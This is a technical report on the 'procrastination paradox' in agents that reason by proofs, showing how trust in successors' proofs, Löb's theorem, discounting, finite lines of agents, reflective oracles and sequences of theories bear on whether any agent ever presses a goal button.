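Logicians had already studied a similar sequence in Yablo's paradox, where each sentence in an endless list states that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them is true, the next must be untrue, but everything after that next sentence is also untrue, which makes it true. Because of this contradiction, none of the sentences can be true, but then every one of them is true. In *Gödelizing the Yablo Sequence*, Cieśliński and Urbaniak (2013) replaced truth with provability, which removes the paradox.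 According to the summary in *The Godel-Yablo paper online* (2012), every sentence in the new sequence is provably equivalent to the consistency statement, and so to every other. A consistent theory cannot prove any of them, and a sound theory cannot refute any of them. In *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, Leach-Krouse (2011) had found sentences of this sort undecidable in two versions, one built on "T does not prove" and the other on "T proves the negation of".

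The button sentence P(t) states that T does not prove that some later agent presses, whereas a Yablo sentence of the first version states that T proves none of the later sentences. The sentences in both sequences are still equivalent to Con.

### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

In some settings, a program can benefit from using Löb's theorem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers two programs that can read each other's source code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. A player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Critch's FairBot follows the same rule as DupocBot and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols,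 that its opponent will cooperate.

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both programs find a proof and cooperate, for large enough k. In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Most of them pictured an endless regress, in which each program has to prove that the other proves that the first one proves something, and so on.

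Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k, and write □<sub>k</sub> for "T proves, in at most k symbols". From the code alone, T proves

□<sub>k</sub>p(k) → p(k),

because a program that finds such a proof cooperates. This has the form of trust, but nobody had to add it as an axiom. With unlimited searches, Löb's theorem would finish the argument. Critch's bounded version does the same for limited ones: if T proves "□<sub>k</sub>p(k) → p(k)" for all k, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

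His proof follows the eleven lines above and counts the symbols. It replaces ψ with a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k but stays well below k. Distribution gives a proof as long as the two it combines, plus a constant. A general proof about all k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits. The proofs therefore fit within the limit when k is large.

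The difficult part is inner necessitation, which requires a bound on how long a proof T needs to verify that another proof exists. Critch argued that, for practical systems, this length should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the other proof. The 2026 work on open-source games proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for one proof system. That bound is good enough because the argument applies this step only to proofs that are very short compared with k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports that this property accounts for about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in the computer-checked version.

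Proofs of this kind can also lead to a bad result. Critch and colleagues describe a program, CUPOD, that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. A proof of defection would cause defection, so by Löb's theorem both copies find such a proof.

In both games, a proof brings about what it asserts. Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. The button rule works the other way round. From the code of agent t, T can prove

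□G(t+1) → not P(t).

Critch and colleagues say that a theory of such programs should also cover self-defeating prophecies, but they do not work through an example.

Suppose we reverse the agents' rule, so that agent t presses exactly when T proves G(t+1). Then every agent presses, even though each needs a proof that a later one will. To see why, let φ be "for every t, G(t)". If T proves φ, then T proves G(t+1) for every t, so every agent presses and φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, and so every agent presses. This works in an ordinary theory, without trust axioms. The reversed agents resemble Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, and the original ones resemble Gödel's.

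### Proving that a search will fail

If the theory is consistent, an agent presses only because its search has failed, so proving that it will press requires proving that there is no proof for it to find. The same difficulty arises in the 2026 paper on open-source games, which describes a program called AntiBot that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and otherwise defects. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Since the proof system is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. So proving that a search through proofs of at most k symbols fails can take more than k symbols.

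One match-up in the paper is especially similar to the button problem. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program, CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. Against FairBot it finds none, so it cooperates. But FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that such a proof would yield another proof, about k symbols long, that the system has no proof of a contradiction in up to about k symbols. For each fixed *n*, a consistent theory of this kind can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in at most *n* symbols, since this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this takes at least *n*<sup>ε</sup> symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. It is an open problem whether about *n* symbols are enough, so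 nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates here.

For button agents with limited searches, the outcome depends on how the limit changes over time. If every agent can search only proofs of up to k symbols, for the same large k, agent 2<sup>k</sup> will press, because its successor's time, written in binary, is too long to fit in a proof. An ordinary theory can prove this in few symbols, because the expression "2<sup>k</sup>" is short though the number is huge. Agent 0 finds that proof and defers, and so do the agents after it for an extremely long time. They don't need to trust one another's proofs, and they are right that some agent will press.

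If the limit rises with time so that later agents always have room for the names, this proof no longer works, and the consistency of T matters again. A short contradiction in T would let every later agent prove that somebody after it will press, and then none of them would press. So a proof of G(t+1) can be extended by a few lines to show that T has no contradiction of length up to roughly agent t+1's limit. If each agent's limit is exponentially larger than the one before, Friedman and Pudlák's bound implies that, at least once the limits are large, any proof of G(t+1) is too long for agent t to find, so agent t presses.

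## A goal indifferent to time, and a rule that permits waiting

The button agents wait because of their goal and their rule, as well as their trust in their successors. A later press satisfies the goal just as well as an earlier one, and the rule treats a proof that somebody will press as a sufficient reason for an agent not to press. Changing the goal or the rule can get the button pressed, but it doesn't repair the agents' theory.

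### Two solutions of one equation

The goal satisfies the equation

G(t) holds exactly when P(t) or G(t+1) holds.

If nobody ever presses the button, P(t) is false for every t, and the equation reduces to the condition that G(t) holds exactly when G(t+1) does. This condition is met if G(t) is true for every t, and also if G(t) is false for every t. Only the second agrees with the meaning of G(t), which is that some agent presses at time t or later. If the only press comes at time 5, the equation makes G(0) to G(5) true but still doesn't determine G(6) or any later value.

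Computer scientists know this equation from temporal logic, a language for describing what a program does over time. In a lecture handout, Katoen gives the law that "eventually φ" holds exactly when φ holds now or "eventually φ" holds at the next step, and notes that laws of this kind can have several solutions. To single out "eventually", we have to add that it is the least solution, the one that accepts as few courses of events as possible. When φ is the button press, every solution accepts all courses of events that contain a press. The least solution accepts only those, while the greatest also accepts the one in which nobody presses.

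The word "until" is ambiguous in the same way. "The agents wait until one of them presses" normally implies that one of them does press. Temporal logic also has a "weak until", which allows them to wait forever. *Liveness Properties in Geometric Logic for Domain-Theoretic Streams* (2023) proves that the ordinary "until" is the least solution of an equation and the weak one is the greatest. For the least solution, the proof starts at the press and works backwards one step at a time, reaching the beginning after finitely many steps. It has no starting point if the agents never press, although they still satisfy the weak "until".

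The agents' six-line derivation uses the equation in only one direction, from "P(t+1) or G(t+2)" to G(t+1). Suppose we replace every G(t) with the sentence 0 = 0. Each agent then presses unless T proves 0 = 0, which it does, so nobody presses. All six lines are still true. The trust in line 3 is harmless here because 0 = 0 is both provable and true, and PA could carry out the whole derivation without extra axioms. The six lines are therefore compatible with the solution of the equation in which G(t) is always true. T contains the full definition of G, but the agents first need it in the longer derivation of a contradiction, at the step from "no agent presses" to "not G(1)".

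For a goal that must hold at every time, the greatest solution is the correct one. Let L(t) be "the lamp is lit at time t and at all later times". L(t) holds exactly when the lamp is lit at time t and L(t+1) holds. If the lamp never goes out, "always true" and "always false" again both satisfy this condition, but here "always true" is correct. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives the same contrast for games with chance moves. The probability of ever reaching a target is the least solution of its equation, and the probability of always staying within a safe set is the greatest. Agents who each keep the lamp lit for one step and leave the rest to their successors therefore achieve their goal, even though they never stop handing it on. The button goal doesn't require any particular agent to act, so each one can leave all the work to its successor.

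### What waiting forever is worth

The 2014 model also leaves the value of waiting undetermined when every copy of the agent waits. If *x* is that value, the equation for *x* reduces to *x* = *x*, which any number from 0 to 1 satisfies. The designers presumably want *x* to be 0, but they have to specify that separately.

The suggester's proof is the same whether *x* is 1 or less. If *x* is 1, the agent makes no mistake by waiting forever, because its utility function values waiting as highly as pressing. The problem is then the utility function. If *x* is below 1, the problem is the agent's trust in its successors.

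Approximation doesn't determine *x*. If we cut off the line of agents after *n* steps and assume a value for the end, waiting passes that value back unchanged. The result is therefore whatever value we assumed, whether 0 or 1, however large *n* gets.

The same difficulty arises in software that checks probabilistic systems. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) design certificates, or evidence that a simple program can check. They study how likely an agent is to reach a target in a Markov decision process, where the agent chooses actions and chance helps determine the next state. Under a fixed strategy, the probability of reaching the target from any state outside it is the average of the probabilities from the states that may follow. Assigning 1 to every state always satisfies these equations, even if the agent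 never reaches the target. The true probabilities are the least solution to the equations.

As a result, an upper bound on a probability is easier to certify than a lower bound. For a lower bound, Chatterjee and colleagues also require a ranking function, which works like a count of the steps remaining. The count is 0 at the target. Everywhere else it must be at least one more than the smallest count among the possible next states. Any state with a claimed probability above 0 must have a finite count.

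We can apply this check to the button, with "pressed" as the target and "not pressed" as the only other state. If the agent presses, the count at "not pressed" is 1. If it waits forever, "not pressed" leads back to itself, so its count *r* would have to be at least *r* + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. The claim that waiting succeeds with probability 1 therefore fails the check, even though it satisfies *x* = *x*.

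When the agent can choose between actions, establishing a lower bound on the best achievable probability of success also requires evidence about a particular strategy. In the button case, the best achievable probability is 1 at every step, even after a million steps of waiting, because some agent could still press the button. An agent that checks only whether success is still possible will therefore always conclude that it is.

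### Forced, permitted or never reached

Under the time-indexed rule, agent t has to wait whenever T proves G(t+1), and with same-theory trust, T always proves it. Agent t can also prove that pressing would achieve the goal, but this proof doesn't affect what the rule requires.

The 2014 agent may take any action that it can prove is at least as good as pressing. Waiting passes this test by the trust argument, and pressing passes because it is as good as itself. The agent therefore presses the button at the first step if the suggester proposes pressing, but never presses it if the suggester always proposes waiting.

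A third agent considers its actions in a fixed order, starting with pressing, and takes the first one it can prove achieves the goal. T proves P(t) → G(t) directly from the definition, so the agent presses at once without considering waiting. This works even in a theory with same-theory trust.

| Rule | Waiting, given same-theory trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait whenever T proves G(t+1) | Forced | Nobody presses |
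| Take any action proved at least as good as pressing | Permitted | Depends on the suggester |
| Try pressing first, and take the first action proved to achieve the goal | Never reached | The first agent presses |

Listing the press first isn't much of a solution, though. If waiting came first, the agent would find the six-line proof and wait. To choose the right order, the designer must already know that the agent should press, which is realistic for a single button but not for a program with thousands of possible actions.

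Another option is to require a proof that waiting is strictly better than pressing. Since pressing already achieves the highest possible value, 1, a consistent theory can't prove this, and the agent presses. But a strict test can block useful changes elsewhere. Fallenstein and Soares describe this problem in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has a proof that rewriting is better than carrying on. If it carries on, it will keep using the same theory, which it can't prove consistent. If that theory is inconsistent, its checker could approve any action, and that action might be the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

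### A sender that should stop in time

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses describe a similar problem in communication protocols in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (2018), a preliminary version of which they presented in 1998. A sender has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a line that always delivers a message after five rounds, so sending it once is enough. Halpern and Moses consider this rule for the sender: if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise, send it.

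No sender can follow this rule. If a sender is about to send, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it shouldn't send, but if it never sends, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so it should. Halpern and Moses had used the rule in a draft of a 1995 book with two colleagues, and it took them several months to notice the problem.

In their setting, whatever an agent knows is true. If the button agents had such knowledge about the whole future, their rule would become "press exactly when no later agent presses". This has the form of Yablo's paradox, so they couldn't follow it either. Agents that rely on proofs can follow their rule because what is provable can differ from what is true.

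Halpern and Moses conclude that the sender should ask what would happen if it didn't send now. With an ordinary logical "if", the statement "If I don't send now, the bit will arrive" is true whenever the sender does send, because the condition is false. They therefore use a counterfactual, which is evaluated in the situation most like the actual one except that the sender skips this round. On a reliable line, a sender following the counterfactual rule can send one message and stop.

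The difficulty returns on a less reliable line, which guarantees delivery only if the sender sends the message infinitely often. If the sender's fixed timetable lists finitely many messages, the line may lose all of them, so the sender has reason to send another. If it lists infinitely many, leaving out any one still leaves infinitely many, so the sender can always skip the next. Halpern and Moses call this a form of the "procrastinator's paradox" and compare it to washing the dishes, which can always wait one more day.

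In Halpern and Moses's solution, the sender sends a message in the first round and afterwards sends one only if it also sent one in the round before. It sends in every round, as a timetable could also require, but a single omission would end the sending for good, so every message is necessary. Likewise, if you decide that dishes you leave today will stay dirty forever, washing them today becomes important. Halpern and Moses admit that people probably wouldn't believe this about themselves, though a designer can build it into a protocol.

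A designer could similarly program every agent after agent 0 never to press the button. If the theory is consistent, agent 0 would then find no proof of G(1) and would press. This works only because agent 0 has no successor it can rely on to press.

### A cost of delay

Now let a press at time t be worth 0.9<sup>t</sup>, and let never pressing be worth 0. Agent 0 gets 1 by pressing now and at most 0.9 by leaving it to a successor. In general, agent t gets 0.9<sup>t</sup> by pressing and at most 0.9<sup>t+1</sup> by waiting, so the tie that allowed the agents to wait is gone.

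In the 2014 model, the value of waiting becomes

EU(0) = 0.9 · EU(π).

If every copy waits, this gives *x* = 0.9*x*, and the only solution is *x* = 0. Any factor below 1 gives the same result, even 0.999999. The approximation that failed before also works now. Starting from an assumed final value of 1, it gives 0.9, then 0.81, and falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. Without discounting, a press after a billion steps is worth 1, while never pressing is worth 0. Discounting shrinks the value of a press towards 0 as it gets later, so a very late press is worth almost the same as none.

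The suggester's six-line proof now fails at its last line, because waiting is worth only 0.9 even if the next copy presses. A consistent theory can prove that pressing is better, so its checker will never approve waiting.

Penalizing delay changes the agents' incentive, but a theory with same-theory trust is still inconsistent, because its trust extends to proofs of 0 = 1 whatever the agents' goal is. The theory therefore still proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and a suggester that found the proof could still get the agent to wait.

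Limiting trust to the one sentence "EU(0) ≥ EU(1)" doesn't help either. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that sentence, and since T now also refutes it, T would be inconsistent.

An agent that discounts later success should still wait in some cases. Suppose the agents have only one attempt, which would succeed with probability 0.5 now but 0.8 at the next step, when a better tool arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, waiting one step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so agent 0 should wait, provided that its successor will actually press. To prove that, it may need to trust its successor's reasoning, and then it faces the Löbian obstacle again. The discount still limits how long waiting can look attractive, because once an attempt would succeed with probability above 0.9, no agent can gain by leaving it to a later one.

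Discounting doesn't help if the value of pressing grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Suppose a press at time t is worth 1.2<sup>t</sup> before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it is worth 1.08<sup>t</sup> afterwards, so every delay increases the value and there is no best time to press. People sometimes call this a procrastination paradox too, but it doesn't depend on trust in successors, and even an agent that could foresee the entire future would face it.

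### Whether the far future should count for less

One of Fallenstein and Soares's partial solutions uses discounting, which also lets them put the goal into Π1 form. They give each time step a discount factor and require the factors to have a finite sum. If the factors are 0.9<sup>t</sup>, the sum is 10, and the factors after step 100 add up to less than 0.0003.

Discounting is hard to accept for some goals. One objection, raised in a discussion of the version with reflective oracles, was that perhaps no finite lifespan for a flourishing civilisation is almost as good as going on indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a civilisation that dies out after 100 steps achieves more than 99.99 percent of the value of one that never dies. A factor closer to 1 only postpones the point by which almost all the value has been achieved. With 0.999999, a civilisation reaches 99 percent of the value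 after about 4.6 million steps. Anyone who thinks there is no such point will not accept the discounted sum as a statement of what they value.

Giving up discounting also has a drawback. An agent that compares only total value has no reason to prefer two units per step forever to one unit per step forever, because both totals are infinite.

Designers don't have to discount the far future to nothing, however. Suppose a press at time t is worth (1 + 0.9<sup>t</sup>)/2, and never pressing is worth 0. An earlier press is always better, so there is no tie and no agent has a reason to wait, but a press in the remotest future is still worth more than one half. The designers would again have to specify the value of waiting forever, because the equation alone would allow anything from 0 to one half.

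The cost of delay can also come from the agent's surroundings. Suppose that at every step there is a 10 percent chance that something destroys the agent before it can act again, and that nobody then presses. The 2014 model has a term for such breakdowns, and with it the value of waiting is

EU(0) = 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · EU(π).

This is the same equation as before, but now it describes an agent that doesn't care when somebody presses. Whatever its designers think about the value of the far future, the agent should press immediately because waiting is risky. If it is certain that nothing can go wrong, pressing now and pressing later are tied again.

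## A line of successors with no last member

Waiting makes sense only if a later agent can press the button, and so far every agent has had a successor. The obvious remedy is to make the line finite. Whether that works depends on the last agent's program and on the theory, as an example with four agents shows.

### Four agents

In an example worked out for this report, the agents are numbered 0 to 3 and T is an ordinary sound theory such as PA. Agents 0, 1 and 2 follow the usual rule, so each waits exactly when T proves that a later agent presses. G(3) is now just P(3), because nobody comes after agent 3. G(4), the claim that some agent presses at time 4 or later, is false by definition, and T refutes it.

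Suppose first that agent 3's program is a single instruction to press. T proves P(3) from the code, and G(3), G(2) and G(1) follow. Agents 0, 1 and 2 therefore wait, and agent 3 presses. None of them has to trust another agent's proofs. Agent 0 doesn't need to know what agents 1 and 2 will do, since its proof is only about agent 3.

Now give agent 3 the same rule as the others, so that it presses unless T proves G(4). Since T refutes G(4), a proof of it would amount to a contradiction, and so

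P(3) holds exactly when T is consistent.

PA is consistent, so agent 3 would press if its turn came. But agent 2 may wait only if T proves that agent 3 will press, and T cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. So agent 2 would press as well. Agents 1 and 0 cannot wait either, because G(2) and G(1) are also equivalent to T's consistency, as they are in the endless line, so agent 0 presses at once.

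In both cases agent 3 would press at time 3. All that differs is whether T can prove it.

A deadline works the same way. Suppose the agents go on forever but the button stops working after time 3. Then G(4) is again false. If the designers wrote the deadline into agent 3's program as an order to press, the earlier agents wait for agent 3 to press. If the deadline is only a fact about the button that T can prove, and agent 3 still follows the usual rule, agent 0 presses immediately.

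The order to press works even without a deadline. If agent 1,000 is programmed to press no matter what, agents 0 to 999 will wait for it, even if the line never ends. But the job then depends on one late press, which is fine only if T describes the world correctly. If the button has a one in a thousand chance of breaking at each step, and T leaves this out, the press at time 1,000 has only about a 37 percent chance of working.

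In a middle case, agent 3 searches for a proof but gives up after looking at all those of up to *k* symbols. Since there are finitely many of these, T can verify case by case that none of them proves G(4), and so T proves that agent 3 will press. Agent 2 can wait if its own search reaches far enough to find that proof. But the case-by-case proof is far longer than *k* symbols, so agent 2 needs a much larger search than agent 3 to find it.

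The agents of Fallenstein and Soares could do something similar. Their suggester is a deterministic program, so an earlier copy of the agent could run the last copy's suggester and checker, then work back to the second-last copy, and so on. Economists call this backward induction, and it is the standard way to solve a problem with a fixed number of steps. But simulating successors this way defeats the purpose of the formal setting, in which successors may be better reasoners than the agent itself.

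### Recursion without a base case

One objection is that the paradox is only a recursion without a base case. A recursive definition settles one case by referring to another. For example, the factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, and so on down, and this works because the factorial of 0 is defined as 1. The button argument moves from agent t+1 to agent t+2 and beyond without ever reaching an agent that presses outright. On this view, the fix is to make the relation between agents and successors well-founded, meaning that every chain of successors ends after finitely many steps.

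A line of successors can be well-founded even if its length isn't fixed in advance. Agent 1 might read a whole number off a dial and pass it on, with each later agent subtracting 1 until one reaches 0 and presses the button. At time 0 nobody knows how long this will take, but it will end whatever number the dial shows.

The objection identifies a real fault in some kinds of reasoning. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take an action *a*. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could apparently save itself some work by doing *a* too. A commenter replied that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent, "You are about to take *a*." The agent would conclude that *a* was safe and take it, whatever *a* was. The commenter wanted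 some particular version of the agent to have done the checking. The post's author accepted the point and added the condition that the copy must have decided for itself, or that there must at least be a well-founded chain of copies. Well-foundedness rules out both the circular reasoning in this example and an endless line of agents that each rely on the next.

For the button, however, well-foundedness is not enough. Go back to the four agents, all following the usual rule, and replace PA with a theory that has same-theory trust. T then proves each of these lines:

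1. □G(4) → G(4). This is same-theory trust.
2. Not G(4). There is no agent 4.
3. Not □G(4). Lines 1 and 2.
4. P(3). This is agent 3's rule.

T, unlike PA, proves that agent 3 will press, as the designers wanted. But a theory with same-theory trust is inconsistent, so T proves every sentence, including G(4), the claim that somebody after agent 3 will press. Agent 3 finds a proof of G(4) and waits, although nobody comes after it. The other three agents find similar proofs and wait too, so nobody presses, even though the line has only four members.

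Line 4 gives no reassurance, since T also proves that agent 3 will not press. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes a similar point about consistency proofs. Even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to believe that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency.

| Theory | Agent 3 presses outright | Agent 3 follows the usual rule |
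|---|---|---|
| Sound, such as PA | Agents 0 to 2 wait, agent 3 presses | Agent 0 presses |
| With same-theory trust | Agents 0 to 2 wait, agent 3 presses | Nobody presses |

A last agent helps if it presses without consulting proofs, or if the agents' theory is sound. For a line of known length, the theory only needs to be consistent, not sound. With four agents, G(1) means "P(1) or P(2) or P(3)", so a theory that proved G(1) and also refuted each part would contradict itself. In an endless line, an ω-inconsistent theory avoids this contradiction because it allows a press at some infinitely large time, but no such time exists below 4.

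This depends on T being able to name the last moment. Suppose the line is endless, and the agents have one extra instruction, which is to press once a program that searches PA's theorems for a contradiction has stopped. Let T be the consistent but unsound theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", with no trust axioms. Agent t's reasoning in T goes like this:

1. The program stops at some time. This follows from the false axiom.
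2. It has not stopped by time t. Agent t can check this by running it.
3. So it stops at time t+1 or later, and the agent at that moment presses.

That is a proof of G(t+1), so agent t waits. The program never stops, every agent waits, and nobody presses the button. According to T, however, this line of waiting agents is well-founded and ends with a press. So even if the designers require a proof that the waiting will end, they still have to ask whether the theory used in the proof is sound.

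### Whether endless lines matter

Another objection is that an endless line of successors is unrealistic. Machines wear out, and many sensible decision methods break down when there are infinitely many steps to consider. If an agent fails only in a situation that will never arise, it is hard to see why the failure matters.

The usual reply is that a person faced with the endless line sees immediately that somebody has to press the button and that waiting won't get it pressed. The formal agent doesn't reach this conclusion, so its formalism is missing a piece of sound reasoning. Designers who want to be confident in an agent's reasoning would want to know what is missing, even if the example is artificial.

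A person looks at the line as a whole and reasons, it seems correctly, that all the agents will do the same thing because they have the same program and face the same situation. So either the first one presses or nobody does. The six-line proof covers only the next agent and what follows if that agent has a proof. An agent that works in ZFC does press, but only because it can't prove that its successor will, so it hasn't found the person's argument either.

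The objection that an endless line is unrealistic is also weaker than it first appears, because same-theory trust leaves the button unpressed even with a realistic line of four agents. The endless line is useful because its failure can be understood without Gödel's theorem, whereas in the line of four the last agent acts on a proof that a nonexistent successor will press the button.

### An oracle in place of proofs

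Jessica Taylor worked out the version of the button argument that uses a reflective oracle instead of formal proofs. The oracle's inventors designed it for a problem in game theory.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the losing player would have chosen differently. The difficulty arises because each program has to predict a program that is predicting it.

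A reflective oracle gets round this by answering some questions at random. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a number *p* between 0 and 1. M may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The oracle's answer, O(M, *p*), must satisfy two conditions:

- if M returns 1 with probability above *p*, the answer is 1;
- if M returns 1 with probability below *p*, the answer is 0.

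If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every program that is certain to finish.

One example is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle can answer by flipping a fair coin, which makes the program return 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to randomize.

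For the button, let P(t) and G(t) now be programs that return 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Taylor's two definitions are

P(t) = 1 − O(G(t+1), 1)

G(t) = P(t) or G(t+1).

The first line makes agent t press if a later press has probability below 1, and lets it press or wait if the probability is exactly 1. This is how an agent should choose if it gets 1 when it or a later agent presses and 0 otherwise, because pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth the probability of a later press. (Taylor's formula as posted has the threshold 0, but the explanation that goes with it, and the proof, need 1.)

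Fallenstein and colleagues' general recipe for an agent with two actions leads to the same rule. It uses a coin whose chance of heads is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the difference between the two actions' values, and the agent asks the oracle whether that chance is above one half. If *g* is the probability of a later press, then *d* is 1 − *g* and the chance of heads is 1 − *g*/2. This is above one half whenever *g* is below 1, and exactly one half when *g* is 1.

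For the second definition, a program that checks agent t, then agent t+1, then agent t+2 and so on will never finish if nobody ever presses, and the oracle's guarantee doesn't cover such a program. G(t) therefore uses the oracle, rather than running G(t+1) directly, to produce a random bit that is 1 with the same probability that G(t+1) returns 1. It first queries whether that probability is above 0.5, then flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails it queries again with 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval in this way. Each round has an even chance of being the last, so the procedure is certain to finish, and it can be shown to output 1 with the right probability.

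Every G(t) must then have probability 1. If some G(t) had a lower probability, so would G(t+1), and agent t would have to press, which would make G(t) certain. But each agent's question then falls exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer. If it answers 1 every time, every agent waits. Both definitions still hold, since each P(t) returns 0 and each G(t) returns 1 because G(t+1) does. Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein found nearly the same paradox in a probabilistic logic that Christiano and colleagues had devised to get around the Löbian obstacle.

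With four agents, the oracle version behaves very differently from same-theory trust. G(4) is a program that always returns 0, so its probability is below 1 and agent 3 has to press, while the other three may press or wait. This agrees with a theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues that a finite group of such agents always plays a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. If all four waited, they would not be in equilibrium, since any of them could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by pressing.

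So the objection about base cases is correct for the oracle. A reflective oracle is never wrong about a program that finishes, and if the line has an end, somebody can in principle run the agents one after another and see who pressed. The oracle can predict a press that never happens only if the line is endless. Even then, a small amount of noise would rule this out. If each agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing by accident, somebody would press with probability 1, and the oracle's prediction would be true. If no agent pressed on purpose, the first press would come after about a thousand steps on average.

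*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. The paper also describes the assumption that all players consult the same oracle as hard to justify. Taylor's agents also make this assumption, which corresponds to the proof-based agents' assumption that they all reason in the same theory.

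## Giving each successor a different theory

So far all the agents have reasoned in one theory T, which cannot trust itself without becoming inconsistent. But a strong theory can often prove a weaker one sound. For example, ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so an agent that works in ZFC can trust a successor that works in PA. That successor then needs its own successor to work in a still weaker theory. An endless line of agents would need an endless sequence of theories T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, in which each trusts the next. That is, for every formula φ(x), T<sub>n</sub> proves "for all x, if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

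The sequence can't loop back to an earlier theory. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that if T<sub>0</sub> proved T<sub>1</sub> consistent, T<sub>1</sub> proved T<sub>2</sub> consistent and T<sub>2</sub> proved T<sub>0</sub> consistent, then T<sub>0</sub> could chain these proofs together and prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. This argument doesn't rule out an endless sequence, because such a sequence never returns to its start.

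Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the procrastination paradox states the theorem that if every theory in such a sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then none of them is sound. This means that the ordinary natural numbers are not a model of any theory in the sequence.

### The button with a sequence of theories

The button gives a short proof, worked out here in the notation of the earlier sections. Write □<sub>n</sub>φ for "T<sub>n</sub> proves φ", and let agent t use theory T<sub>t</sub>. It waits exactly when that theory proves that a later agent presses:

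P(t) holds exactly when □<sub>t</sub>G(t+1) fails.

G(t) still means that some agent at time t or later presses the button. Suppose also that a program can list the theories in order, so that "T<sub>n</sub> proves φ" is a single formula of arithmetic with n as a variable. The diagonal lemma then gives P(t) as before.

T<sub>t</sub> can now prove each of these lines:

1. P(t+1) or □<sub>t+1</sub>G(t+2). This is agent t+1's rule.
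2. P(t+1) → G(t+1). Definition of G.
3. □<sub>t+1</sub>G(t+2) → G(t+2). T<sub>t</sub> trusts T<sub>t+1</sub>.
4. G(t+2) → G(t+1). Definition of G.
5. □<sub>t+1</sub>G(t+2) → G(t+1). Lines 3 and 4.
6. G(t+1). Lines 1, 2 and 5, by cases.

So agent t waits, as does every other agent, and nobody ever presses the button. But T<sub>0</sub> has proved G(1), T<sub>1</sub> has proved G(2), and so on, so every theory in the sequence has proved a false statement.

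This derivation differs from the one for a single theory only in its subscripts. They matter in line 3, because Löb's theorem applies only when a theory trusts its own proofs. Here T<sub>t</sub> trusts a different theory, so it need not prove 0 = 1. Line 3 is still false, as it was for a single theory. Starting the sequence with a better theory doesn't help, since any theory that proves T<sub>1</sub> sound has proved something false.

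Fallenstein and Soares point out that the button argument defeats this attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle, as it defeats the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues.

### Wrong about every agent together, right about each one

T<sub>0</sub> correctly proves, for each individual agent, that the agent waits. Agent 7, for instance, waits because T<sub>7</sub> proves G(8), and PA can check that proof by calculation. The same holds for any other specific agent, and T<sub>0</sub> contains PA. So T<sub>0</sub> refutes P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on, while also proving G(1), which makes it ω-inconsistent.

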